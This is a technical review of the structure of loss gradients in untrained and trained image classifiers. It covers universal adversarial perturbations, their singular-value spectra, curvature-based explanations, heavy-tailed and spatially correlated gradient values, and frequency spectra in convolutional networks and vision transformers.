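A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and multiplies each patch by the same weight matrix. Layers of "attention" then combine the patches by computing weighted averages across them. A 224×224 colour image cut into patches of 16×16 pixels has 196 patches with 768 values each.

This design can give the gradient structure even when the weights are Gaussian. If the later layers responded to all patches in the same way, the gradient would repeat one pattern of 768 values in every patch. An attacker who repeated a random pattern in every patch would typically get an alignment of 0.036 with that gradient, which is 14 times the isotropic value. Real networks also use each patch's position, so their gradients should repeat less exactly. Movahedi and colleagues did find favoured directions in a vision transformer, but they had removed its normalisation layers to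 simplify the analysis.

Recent theory describes properties of untrained transformers other than gradient direction. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, predicted how much gradient size grows from layer to layer and matched the predictions to measurements in deep vision transformers. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) calculates how the internal representations of different parts of one input become more alike with depth.

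In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random texts to untrained language models and found that the internal representations of different texts pointed in similar directions. The shared direction depended on the random weights. A GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same next token, out of about 50,000 possible tokens, for 10.2% of 10,000 random texts. With a different set of random weights, the most common prediction was a different token. The effect was much weaker in a small model with the LLaMA-2 architecture, where the most common prediction never accounted for more than 0.09% of texts.

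Li and colleagues measured representations, not gradients. In a ReLU network, similar representations activate similar sets of units, which keeps the gradients similar. This suggests that the gradients of untrained transformers may also share a direction. Measuring the cosines between different images' gradients in one untrained vision transformer would test this directly.

Some of the initial structure appears to persist after training begins. Li and colleagues could still identify a model's original random weights from its biases after extensive training. Movahedi and colleagues found that, early in training, the gradient's second moments move towards the covariance of the training images, filtered through the directions the architecture already favoured.

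## Gradient directions of trained classifiers across images

Before training, a wide fully connected network gives different images similar gradients. Training could strengthen or weaken this similarity. One can test this by searching for a single perturbation that changes the predicted labels of many images. If gradient directions are isotropic and boundaries are flat, no such perturbation should change more labels on new images than random noise of the same length.

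### What isotropy predicts for a shared perturbation

Suppose that an attacker adds up the gradient directions of n images and rescales the sum to length one. If the directions are independent and isotropic and n is much smaller than d, they are nearly perpendicular, so the sum has a length of about √n. Its dot product with any one of the n directions is 1, from that direction itself, plus n − 1 small terms with random signs, which add up to about √(n/d). Dividing by √n gives a cosine of

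1/√n, give or take 1/√d.

The sum of 100 unit-length gradients, each from an image with d = 150,528 pixel values, has a cosine of about 0.1 with each of those gradients, because each one is part of the sum. The gradient of a new image is not part of the sum, so its cosine with the sum is typically only about 1/√d, or 0.0026, which is the size expected by chance.

A cleverer way of combining the gradients would not help on new images. The gradients of new images are independent of any direction the attacker derives from the old ones, so that direction's alignment with them has the same distribution as random noise's. If gradient directions are also unrelated to boundary distances, the perturbation changes the labels of new images as often as random noise does.

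Even for images the attacker has seen, there is a limit to how closely one direction can align with the gradients. Its squared cosines with n gradients sum to at most the largest squared singular value of the gradient matrix. For 10,000 isotropic gradients of this size, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts that value at about 1.58, so the root-mean-square cosine can't exceed √(1.58/10,000), or about 0.0126.

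### Universal perturbations on ImageNet

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for such perturbations using 10,000 ImageNet training images, an average of ten per class. They started from zero and went through the images several times. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they used the DeepFool algorithm to find the smallest extra change that would carry the perturbed image across a decision boundary. They added this change to the perturbation and shrank the result if it exceeded the permitted size. DeepFool treats the nearby boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.

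They set two limits for pixel values from 0 to 255. One was a Euclidean length of 2,000, or 4% of the length of an average image. The other was a change of 10 in any pixel value. The table shows the fooling rates for six networks.

| | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 2,000, images used in the search | 85.4% | 85.9% | 90.7% | 86.9% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
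| Length 2,000, new images | 85.6% | 87.0% | 90.3% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| At most 10 per pixel value, new images | 93.3% | 93.7% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 78.9% | 84.0% |

The perturbations worked almost as well on the 50,000 new images as on the images used to compute them. Random vectors of length 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels. If gradient directions were isotropic across images, the computed perturbation should have changed the same share of labels on new images.

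Isotropy also fails to explain the result on the images used in the search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give √d times the boundary distance as about 20,000 for most images. Since √d is about 390, the distance r is about 51, and a perturbation of length 2,000 reaches a flat boundary only if its cosine with the gradient is at least 51/2,000, or about 0.026. If the gradients were isotropic, the squared cosines between any one direction and the gradients of all 10,000 images would add up to at most about 1.58, so no direction could reach that cosine for more than about 2,400 images. The computed perturbation changed the labels of more than 8,500.

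A much smaller sample of 500 images, fewer than one per class, was enough for the algorithm to find a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's labels on more than 30% of new images. Adding up the smallest adversarial perturbation for each image worked far less well than the algorithm at the same length. One possible reason is that perturbations with opposite signs cancel in the sum, as they do in the mean resultant length.

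The perturbations also transferred between networks. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels assigned by each of the other five networks. The common gradient direction of an untrained fully connected network depends on its random weights, so it would not transfer like this. The transfer suggests that the training images, the architectures or both push different networks towards some of the same directions.

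### The spectrum of boundary normals

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the smallest adversarial perturbation of each validation image, scaled it to length one, and stacked these vectors into a matrix to examine their shared structure directly. Each vector is called a boundary normal because it is perpendicular to the decision boundary where it crosses. With two classes and a flat boundary, it points the same way as the loss gradient, but with more classes the two can differ.

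For CaffeNet, the singular values of this matrix fell quickly, while those of the same number of random unit vectors fell slowly. The random vectors show how much unevenness to expect from chance, so the difference is good evidence that the normals favour a small number of directions.

They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used to compute those vectors. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole pixel space and 85% for the computed perturbation. If the normals were isotropic, the singular vectors would have no special relation to new images, and the first two rates would be equal.

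The flat-boundary model gives a rough prediction for both rates, though the paper does not include this calculation. The calculation assumes that every image is at the typical distance of 51, that only the nearest boundary matters, and that the normals lie entirely within the 100-dimensional subspace. In the whole space, a random vector succeeds if its alignment is at least r√d/ε = 20,000/2,000 = 10 standard deviations above zero. In the subspace, 100 replaces d, so the threshold falls to 51 × 10/2,000 = 0.26 standard deviations.

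| Source of the random vector | Standard deviations needed | Predicted fooling rate | Observed fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pixel space | 10 | less than 10⁻²³ | 10% |
| First 100 singular vectors | 0.26 | 40% | 38% |

The subspace prediction fits because a random step in the subspace can easily take a typical image across a decision boundary. At such short distances, the success probability changes slowly with distance, so using one typical distance for every image has little effect on the prediction. In the whole space, a random step almost never takes a typical image across a boundary, and nearly all the successes come from images unusually close to one. The calculation misses these successes because it uses only the typical distance. If the distances were exponentially distributed with a mean of 51, the predictions would be about 4% for the whole space and still 40% for the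 subspace.

Even 4% is well short of 10%. With a flat boundary and one rival class, no image's chance exceeds one half, so a rate of 10% would require at least a fifth of the images to lie close to a boundary. This isn't implausible for such an old network. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) reports that AlexNet, which is nearly identical to CaffeNet, classified only 58% of 2,000 ImageNet test images correctly, and a network that is often wrong probably has many images close to a boundary. Images near several boundaries would have a better chance than one half, and boundaries that curve towards the image would also raise the chance. The AlexNet experiment also supports the estimate of r, because the average DeepFool perturbation had a length of 64.

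The close fit for the subspace is partly luck. Taken literally, 38% implies that the subspace contains about 70% of the squared length of a typical normal. But the prediction only falls to 28% when this share is 20%, and crossing the boundaries with other rival classes could account for the difference.

The share puts an upper limit on the effective dimension. If a share s of the average squared length lies in 100 dimensions, the mean squared cosine between two normals is at least s²/100, so the effective dimension is at most 100/s². That is about 200 for a share of 70% and 2,500 for a share of 20%, both far below the roughly 150,000 for isotropic directions.

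### Viable subspaces

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when an attack confined to a given subspace can succeed. They considered two-class classifiers and the images of one class. They call a subspace V adversarially (α, δ)-viable if the projection of the gradient direction onto V has length at least α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of these images. An attacker who knows the gradient can follow this projection, and its length is the best alignment with the gradient available within V.

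This setting gives the attacker more freedom than a universal perturbation does, because the attacker may choose a different perturbation in V for each image. The images have to share one direction only when V is a line.

For a random subspace of dimension k, the best alignment is about √(k/d), as Fawzi and colleagues found. In terms of viability, for any t between 0 and √(k/d), the subspace is viable with

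α = √(k/d) − t and δ = 2·exp(−t²d/2).

For images with 150,528 pixel values, the projection of the gradient direction onto a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions has length at least 0.09 for 99.9% of images. For k = 1, the formula gives a δ above 1, so it guarantees nothing about a single random direction. Like the alignment law, the bound holds for any distribution of gradients, so a successful attack in a random subspace is not evidence that gradients share directions.

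Their theorem about eigenvectors does depend on the gradients. Let s be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how the gradient directions vary. The theorem states that the subspace spanned by the corresponding eigenvectors is viable for any α below √s, with

δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²).

The proof is short if we use the second-moment matrix, because the squared length of the projection then averages s and the squared length outside the subspace averages 1 − s. For the projection to be shorter than α, the squared length outside must exceed 1 − α², and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²). If 100 eigenvectors capture 70% of the squared length, at least 60% of images have a projection of length 0.5 or more. For isotropic gradients, 100 directions capture less than 0.07% of the squared length, so the theorem gives almost no guarantee.

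A fooling rate follows from viability by the success formula, where α is the alignment and the estimated boundary distance is the score divided by the length of its gradient. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that if the gradient changes at a bounded rate, the fooling rate is at least the share of images with an estimated distance of at most αε/2, minus δ and minus the share of images with very weak gradients. The factor of one half accounts for curvature, and the guarantee covers only perturbations short enough for the gradient to stay roughly the same.

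The experiments computed the gradient directions of 1,000 examples and used the top eigenvector as a universal perturbation on separate test data. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest for every model, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the length of the perturbation.

These three models are far simpler than an ImageNet classifier. Two were ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, tested on simulated Gaussian data with 784 values per example. One had entirely random weights, and the other had only its output layer trained. The third was LeNet, a small convolutional network fully trained to tell handwritten 0s from 8s. The experiments confirm the theorems where the spectrum has a dominant eigenvalue, but they don't show how common such spectra are among large classifiers.

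The experiments also subtracted the average gradient direction before computing the eigenvalues, which can hide the structure that matters most to an attacker. A linear classifier's score has the same gradient at every image, so subtracting the average leaves nothing, even though that shared direction is a perfect universal perturbation for one class. The theorem still holds with the average subtracted, but its guarantee is weaker. The second-moment matrix avoids this problem because it keeps the average.

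### Shared directions from a few dozen images

In *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 with the top eigenvector of the loss gradients' second-moment matrix, computed without subtracting the average gradient. This vector changed far more predicted labels than a random one. They didn't rescale the gradients to length one, so images with large gradients counted for more. That weighting suits an attacker who wants to raise the loss, but it makes the eigenvector a less direct measure of how the gradient directions are spread.

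An eigenvector has no preferred sign, but adding it and subtracting it can affect the labels very differently, so Cui and colleagues tried both signs and kept the better one. They also recomputed the gradients after each step, using only the images whose labels had not yet changed. In their tests, the resulting perturbations had an attack rate around 20% higher than that of existing methods.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found shared directions without using a loss or any labels. They looked for the perturbation that most changes the output of one hidden layer. For a small perturbation, that change is approximately the perturbation multiplied by the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixel values. They stacked the Jacobians of a batch of images and searched for the perturbation that produces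 the largest combined change while altering each pixel value by at most 10. If the perturbation and the change in output were both measured by Euclidean length, the solution would be the top singular vector of the stacked matrix. They used different norms for the two, which makes the solution a generalised singular vector, called a (p, q)-singular vector.

The best perturbations computed from 64 images changed 60% of the predicted labels for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50 on 50,000 ImageNet images. With 16 images, the rate for VGG-19 was still 56%. Attacking layers near the input tended to work better than attacking layers near the end. A few images are therefore enough to find directions to which a network's early layers are sensitive on most images. These results are indirect evidence about loss gradients, because the attack maximises the change in a hidden layer instead of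 the change in the loss.

### Curvature as a rival explanation

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) argues that universal perturbations work because the decision boundaries near different images curve towards those images along the same directions. Universal perturbations therefore don't necessarily work by aligning with gradients.

If an attacker moves an image exactly at right angles to the boundary normal, the image never reaches a flat boundary, but it reaches one that curves around it in a circle of radius R after a distance of √(2Rr − r²), where r is the image's initial distance from the boundary. With r = 51, a sideways step of length 2,000 is enough for any radius up to about 39,000, most of the length of an average image. A boundary with that radius would look almost flat, since it bends by only 51 over a distance of 2,000.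 A step of the same length in the opposite direction also crosses it.

They begin their argument against the flat model with a theorem. If the boundary normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace and all boundary distances equal r, then some perturbation of length r√(em)/δ, where e ≈ 2.718, changes the labels of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images. An image counts if either adding or subtracting the perturbation changes its label. They observe that m is typically larger than the number of classes in deep networks, so the bound is too large to explain universal perturbations fully.

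But the bound is looser than necessary. For m = 100 and a target of 85%, it gives a length of 5,600 at r = 51, whereas the Gaussian approximation gives about 2,700. The approximation predicts that adding or subtracting a random vector of length 2,000 drawn from the subspace would change about 80% of labels. Shared normals could therefore explain much of CaffeNet's vulnerability if 100 directions capture most of each normal.

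A second theorem covers curved boundaries. Let κ measure how strongly the boundary curves towards the image along most directions of an m-dimensional subspace, with the boundary distance as the unit of length. Some perturbation of length

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

then changes the label of nearly all images, apart from a share δ and an allowance for directions that curve too little. The second term is essentially the sideways step. The first allows for random vectors that point partly away from the boundary, and it makes the guarantee demanding. For m = 100, δ = 15% and a length of 2,000, the radius of curvature would have to be several thousand instead of 39,000.

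The experiment is more persuasive than the bounds. For a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the matrix of second derivatives at boundary points near 100 training images. The leading eigenvectors of this average are the directions in which the boundaries curve most strongly towards the images. Random vectors from the space spanned by these eigenvectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images. These vectors were a fifth as long as ordinary random noise must be to change most labels. Random vectors of the same length from the space of boundary normals changed fewer labels. The earlier algorithm changed about as many labels as the curved directions did, but required at least 2,000 images.

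With two classes and flat boundaries, a random vector could have changed at most half of the labels on average. This limit doesn't strictly apply to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Even with a linear classifier, one perturbation that raises the score of a single class can change most of the labels when there are ten classes. Still, the direct comparison between the two subspaces supports curvature as the explanation for this small network. The paper also shows slices of the boundaries of LeNet and CaffeNet, where the boundaries curve towards the images along universal perturbations and are comparatively flat along random directions.

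The two explanations overlap. Suppose the gap between two class scores includes a term c(v·x)²/2, where v is a fixed direction and x is the image. The second derivative of this term along v is c at every image. Its gradient is c(v·x)v, which stays on the same axis but changes size and sign with the image. Shared curvature therefore shows up in the second-moment matrix of the gradients, even though the average gradient may be zero.

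Jetley and colleagues found this overlap in trained networks. They first located the curved directions from second derivatives, as in the earlier study. They then computed the singular vectors of a matrix of stacked DeepFool perturbations, which requires only first derivatives, and these vectors behaved in much the same way. (In a ReLU network the exact curvature is zero or undefined everywhere, because the network is piecewise linear. The measured curvature describes a smooth approximation over a finite distance.)

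They also plotted how class scores change as an image moves along one of these directions. The curves had almost the same shape for different images, apart from a shift up or down, and many were nearly symmetric. For example, either adding or subtracting one pattern made a CIFAR-10 network change its prediction for a bird image to "frog". If images shared gradients and the boundary between two classes were flat, only one of the two signs would work, so this symmetry is good evidence that curvature contributes.

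Curvature can make one perturbation work on nearly all images even when the gradients are exactly isotropic. Dohmatob and colleagues give the example of a class that fills a ball of radius one uniformly. The gradient at each point lies along the line through the centre, so the gradient directions are uniform on the sphere. At 3,072 dimensions, their bound shows that any fixed perturbation of length 0.1 moves at least 97.8% of the points out of the ball. All directions work equally well here, so a random perturbation does as well as a carefully chosen one. A universal perturbation is therefore evidence against isotropy only if it works much better than random noise, as it does on ImageNet.

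### What the shared directions represent

The directions that many gradients share are also ones the network uses to recognise images. Jetley and colleagues projected images onto the leading singular vectors of the DeepFool perturbations, discarding the rest of each image, and measured the network's accuracy. In many cases, a fairly small share of the directions preserved nearly all of the original accuracy. Directions with small singular values contributed little.

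This limits how much of the shared structure a defender can remove. In one test, AlexNet's input images were shrunk from 227 to 100 pixels on each side and then enlarged again. Accuracy fell from 58% to 48%, while the share of labels changed by perturbations computed for the original network fell from 100% to 42%. Making the perturbations ten times longer brought this share back to 88%, although they were still very small compared with the images.

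Universal perturbations often push images towards the same few labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label most of its images received after the perturbation. The arrows formed separate groups, most of which led mainly to one label. This helps explain why the signs don't cancel as they do with two classes, because a direction that raises the score of one class above all the others can change the label of an image from any other class.

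A gradient also has a part that is specific to its image. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared the information in universal and image-specific perturbations in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They gave each image from a ten-class subset of ImageNet a random new label and added a perturbation that pushed a trained network towards that label. They then trained a new network on these images with their new labels. Only the perturbation connected an image to its new label, so the new network could learn about the real classes only from the perturbations.

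On ordinary test images, networks trained with image-specific perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy and those trained with universal ones reached 23.2%, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy fell as more images shared each perturbation, from 57.4% with 8 images to 34.3% with 16 and 21.8% with 32. Image-specific perturbations therefore contain much useful information that is lost when many images share one. For an attacker who studies past gradients, this means that the common directions are a good start but leave out much of the information in a new image's own gradient.

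### Newer networks and training methods

CaffeNet and LeNet are old networks, but the basic finding extends to more recent ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a newer algorithm on five convolutional networks in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, limiting the change in each pixel value to 10 out of 255. It changed between 93% and 98% of labels, averaging 96%, compared with 82% for the original algorithm, so the older fooling rates underestimated how vulnerable these networks are to a single perturbation.

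*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports attack success rates of around 90% against both vision transformers and convolutional networks when the attacker knows the model. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with simpler layers that also mix information between patches, was even more vulnerable. Perturbations transferred less well to the transformers. One computed for a Mixer succeeded on 43% of images for ResNet-18 and 31% for ResNet-50, but on only 15% to 17% for two transformers. This suggests that a transformer's gradients also tend towards directions shared across images, but not the same directions as in other architectures.

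The training method matters as well as the architecture. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared ResNet-50 networks whose internal layers were trained with or without labels. Universal perturbations reduced accuracy by 50% for the network trained with labels and by 38% for MoCoV3, the most resistant of those trained without them. These accuracy losses aren't comparable with fooling rates. Across all the attacks tested, switching to a vision transformer made MoCoV3 less robust but made DINO, another method that needs no labels, more robust.

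We can't infer from high fooling rates how many directions the gradients share. The rapid decline in singular values and the 38% fooling rate come from CaffeNet, and a transformer could be just as vulnerable with a different spectrum. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied "low-rank" perturbations on networks including a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network, which is trained on perturbed images to make it resistant. They note in their proof that the loss gradient at an image is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, so it lies in a space with no more dimensions than there are classes. But this space differs from image to image, and with 1,000 classes, the spaces of about 150 images could together fill all 150,528 input dimensions.

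Their singular values likewise describe structure within one image's perturbation, treated as a grid of pixels, so they are not evidence of directions shared across images. Their attack is better evidence, because it restricts existing black-box attacks to a subspace learned from a different model and different images. This made those attacks more efficient, so some favoured directions must carry over between images and models.

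In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), attacks on 100 images concentrated on a few of 20 singular directions when the network was highly compressible, but used all 20 in an ordinary network. How strongly attacks share directions therefore depends on training. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), removing seven dimensions from the perturbations to a network with 784 inputs eliminated about two thirds of their effect. Removing seven random dimensions had almost no effect, as expected, since they contain on average only 0.9% of a perturbation's squared length. The method uses the network's activation pattern at a given input, so the result may reflect how well an image predicts its own gradient more than how much different images share gradient directions. Whether the method extends to attention layers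 is an open question.

Training against universal perturbations doesn't easily remove the shared directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more passes through the data, adding one of ten universal perturbations to half of the images. A newly computed perturbation still changed 76% of the network's labels, compared with 94% before, and repeating the procedure brought no further improvement. One reason may be that a network has many universal perturbations, so learning to resist some leaves others available. Five they computed for GoogLeNet had pairwise cosines of at most 0.1. Standard adversarial training uses a fresh perturbation for each image and might change the singular values of the loss gradients more. Measuring these values across images before and after such training would show whether it spreads the gradients over more directions or only makes them smaller.

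## Pixel values and spatial structure within a gradient

Universal perturbations show that the gradients of trained classifiers are not isotropic. The values inside a gradient could still follow a bell curve, or gradients could still be Gaussian with unequal variances. To check these weaker claims, we have to look at how large the values are and how they are arranged over the image.

### The sizes of the values

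In *Neural gradients are near-lognormal*, Chmiel and colleagues found that hidden-layer gradients fit a lognormal distribution much better than a normal one. The logarithm of a lognormal variable is Gaussian, which makes very small and very large values common. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the gradients' absolute values and each fitted curve. For four ImageNet classifiers, this gap averaged 0.22 to 0.38 for the normal distribution and 0.02 to 0.07 for the lognormal.

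The normal curve fits poorly partly because absolute values are never negative. But exactly Gaussian gradients would make both gaps about 0.1, assuming that each fitted curve matches the mean and standard deviation of the values or of their logarithms. These gradients therefore have much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

Chmiel and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about pixels, because they measured derivatives with respect to the outputs of hidden layers, left out the zeros, and averaged over layers and training. The derivative for a pixel value is a weighted sum of the derivatives for all the first-layer units that the pixel feeds into. In VGG-16, a typical pixel feeds into 576 units. Sums of many terms tend towards a Gaussian, so pixel derivatives can have much lighter tails than hidden-layer ones.

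Direct measurements suggest that the tails are only moderately heavy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the average, large enough to distort the colour scale in a picture of the gradient. It recommends capping the values at the 99th percentile. In a Gaussian gradient with 150,528 values, the largest would typically be less than twice the 99th percentile, so capping would make little difference.

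The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, gives a more precise comparison. It is zero if all pixels have derivatives of the same size and close to 100% if one pixel accounts for nearly all of the total. For Gaussian values it is √2 − 1, or 41.4%. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) reports an average of 46.5% for EfficientNet classifiers with standard training. A lognormal distribution as wide as those that Chmiel and colleagues found in ImageNet networks would have an index of at least 85%. The comparison with 41.4% assumes that the index treats the three colour channels separately, because combining them first would lower the Gaussian value.

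Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, also tested whether gradients are sparse, with a few large values accounting for most of the gradient. They found no significant sparsity in the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, whether they expressed the gradients in pixels, wavelets (short, localised waves) or principal components.

### Heavy tails from uneven regions

Differences between regions of the image are enough to produce tails of this size. Suppose that the derivative for pixel value i is sᵢZᵢ, where Zᵢ is a standard Gaussian number and sᵢ is a local scale, which might be larger on an object than on the background. Within a region of constant scale, the derivatives are exactly Gaussian. When we pool all the regions, the excess kurtosis is

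3 × [mean(s⁴) / mean(s²)² − 1].

This is positive whenever the scales differ, because the average of a squared quantity is then larger than the square of its average.

For example, if the scale is 3 on a tenth of the pixels and 1 on the rest, the excess kurtosis is 5.3, and 1.8% of the values lie more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. The Gini index is 46.4%, almost exactly the value for EfficientNet. A modest difference in scale between object and background would be enough to produce this index, though other patterns could too.

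In this example, a tenth of the pixels hold half of the gradient's squared length. An attacker who confines random noise to these pixels gets a typical alignment 2.2 times the isotropic value, but has to find the pixels first. If objects are equally likely to appear anywhere, the differences between pixels average out over many images, and the second-moment matrix can exactly match that of isotropic gradients. The gradient directions are still not Gaussian. If they were, uncorrelated derivatives would be independent, but the sizes of nearby derivatives rise and fall together even when the derivatives are uncorrelated.

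### Correlations between neighbouring pixels

The derivatives of neighbouring pixels are correlated in sign as well as size. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by dividing each gradient into square tiles, replacing the values in each tile with their average, and measuring the cosine between the result and the original. If the values were independent, tiles of k × k pixels would give a cosine of about 1/k, because averaging leaves one free value out of every k². Ilyas and colleagues concluded that nearby pixels tend to have similar derivatives, just as they tend to have similar colours.

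In *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020) measured the autocorrelation of true gradients, meaning the correlation between the derivatives of two pixels as a function of the displacement between them. They used 100 MNIST images on a LeNet-like network and 50 ImageNet images on VGG-16 with batch normalisation. In both cases, the derivatives of nearby pixels were substantially correlated.

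An attacker can use this correlation without knowing anything about the image. Smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, aligns better on average with such gradients than isotropic noise does.

### A Gaussian model that ties neighbours together

Sahu and colleagues modeled these correlations with a Gaussian Markov random field. It treats the gradient as a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which would be a multiple of the identity if the gradient were isotropic. They specify the model through Λ, the inverse of Σ. A zero entry in Λ means that the gradient values at two pixels are independent given the values at all the others, so the model needs nonzero entries only for pixels that are close together.

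For MNIST, three numbers describe the 784 × 784 matrix Λ: α on the diagonal, β for horizontal and vertical neighbours, and γ for diagonal neighbours. Given the rest of the gradient, the expected derivative at a pixel is −β/α times the sum of the derivatives at its four nearest neighbours plus −γ/α times the sum at its four diagonal neighbours. With the published coefficients, these weights are 0.243 and −0.013, so the expected derivative is close to the average over the four nearest neighbours. For ImageNet, Sahu and colleagues added a coefficient that links the colour channels of the same pixel.

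The eigenvectors of Λ are Fourier waves. To see why, consider the wave e^(i(px + qy)), where x and y are a pixel's column and row, and p and q set how quickly the wave oscillates in each direction. Shifting the wave by one column multiplies it by e^(ip) or e^(−ip), the same factor at every pixel. Multiplying a vector by Λ adds up shifted copies of it with the weights α, β and γ. (The model joins opposite edges of the image, so that every pixel has eight neighbours.) The result is therefore the original wave multiplied by a constant,

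λ(p, q) = α + 2β(cos p + cos q) + 4γ cos p cos q.

So the wave is an eigenvector of Λ with eigenvalue λ, and of Σ with eigenvalue 1/λ, which is the variance of the gradient along the wave. Reversing the wave's direction doesn't change λ, so ordinary sine and cosine waves are eigenvectors too. The same argument works for any covariance that depends only on the displacement between pixels.

With the published MNIST coefficients, the gradient's variance along a uniform change in brightness is about 24 times its variance along a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard. The mean squared alignment is about 7.8 times the isotropic value for uniform brightness and about a third of the isotropic value for the checkerboard. The effective dimension is about 390 out of 784. This bias toward smooth patterns restricts gradients far less than the shared directions in CaffeNet do.

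To fit the coefficients without seeing any gradients, Sahu and colleagues draw a random Gaussian vector z, add a small multiple δz to an image, and divide the change in loss by δ. Multiplying z by the result gives a rough estimate of the gradient. They then choose the coefficients that minimise

tr(SΛ) − log det Λ,

where S is the average of each estimate times its transpose. This gives the Gaussian model under which the estimates are most likely. Because the eigenvectors are waves, the second term is just the sum of the logarithms of λ, which a fast Fourier transform can compute without handling the full matrix. The fits used 25 estimates for MNIST and 100 for each ImageNet network.

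But this procedure can't produce the published coefficients. Each estimate is a multiple of z, whose neighbouring values are independent, and the gradient determines only the multiple. If g is the gradient direction and L its length, the average of S for small steps is L²(I + 2ggᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. The variance along one wave can then be at most three times the variance along another, not 24 times. Chance doesn't explain the gap either. The published coefficients imply a correlation of 0.37 between neighbouring pixels, whereas in a random vector of this size it is typically within 0.03 of zero. Sahu and colleagues probably fitted the model in a way the paper doesn't describe. Their autocorrelation plots are better evidence of spatial structure because they use true gradients.

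The model also gives every pixel the same variance, so its pooled coordinates are Gaussian and lack the heavy tails of real gradients. A more realistic model would multiply a smooth Gaussian field by a local scale that depends on the image.

### Frequencies in different networks

If gradients favour smooth patterns, their spectrum should contain more power at low frequencies than at high ones. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measured the spectrum's power-weighted average frequency in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the average was 0.263 for ResNet-50 and 0.222 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They had first replaced the gradient's values with values based on their ranks, so these numbers are useful only for comparing networks.

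Part of the high-frequency content of convolutional networks comes from the ReLU function, which has a sharp corner at zero. In a small convolutional network, replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation lowered the average frequency from 0.390 to 0.202. This explanation doesn't work for transformers, where a version with ReLU had a slightly lower average frequency (0.239) than one with the smoother GELU function (0.248). Batch normalisation generally increased the high-frequency content considerably, while depth had little effect.

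Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, compared 12 ImageNet models. They averaged the gradients of a batch of images, took the logarithm of one plus the magnitude at each frequency, and calculated the share of the total in the upper half of the frequency range. A flat spectrum, which isotropic gradients would have on average, gives a share of about 0.5. They also added noise of about 1/255 per pixel value to each image and measured the cosine between the gradients before and after. The table shows some of their results.

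| Network | Training | High-frequency share | Cosine after slight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Standard | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Standard | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Swin-B | Standard | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 (two versions) | Adversarial | 0.31 and 0.35 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B | Adversarial | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The share doesn't cleanly separate convolutional networks from transformers. ViT-B/16 has a low share, but Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, has the same share as ResNet-50. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that attacks on transformers, including a Swin-B, work mainly through low and middle frequencies, but it analysed perturbed CIFAR-10 images instead of gradients. Adversarial training makes a clearer difference.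 All three networks trained this way have a lower share than any of the others, and the difference appears within both the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B architecture.

The shares near 0.5 don't show that the gradients of ordinary networks are isotropic, because logarithms compress large differences in power. A spectrum with a strong low-frequency peak can still have a share close to 0.5. Even a flat spectrum doesn't show whether the gradients of different images have directions in common.

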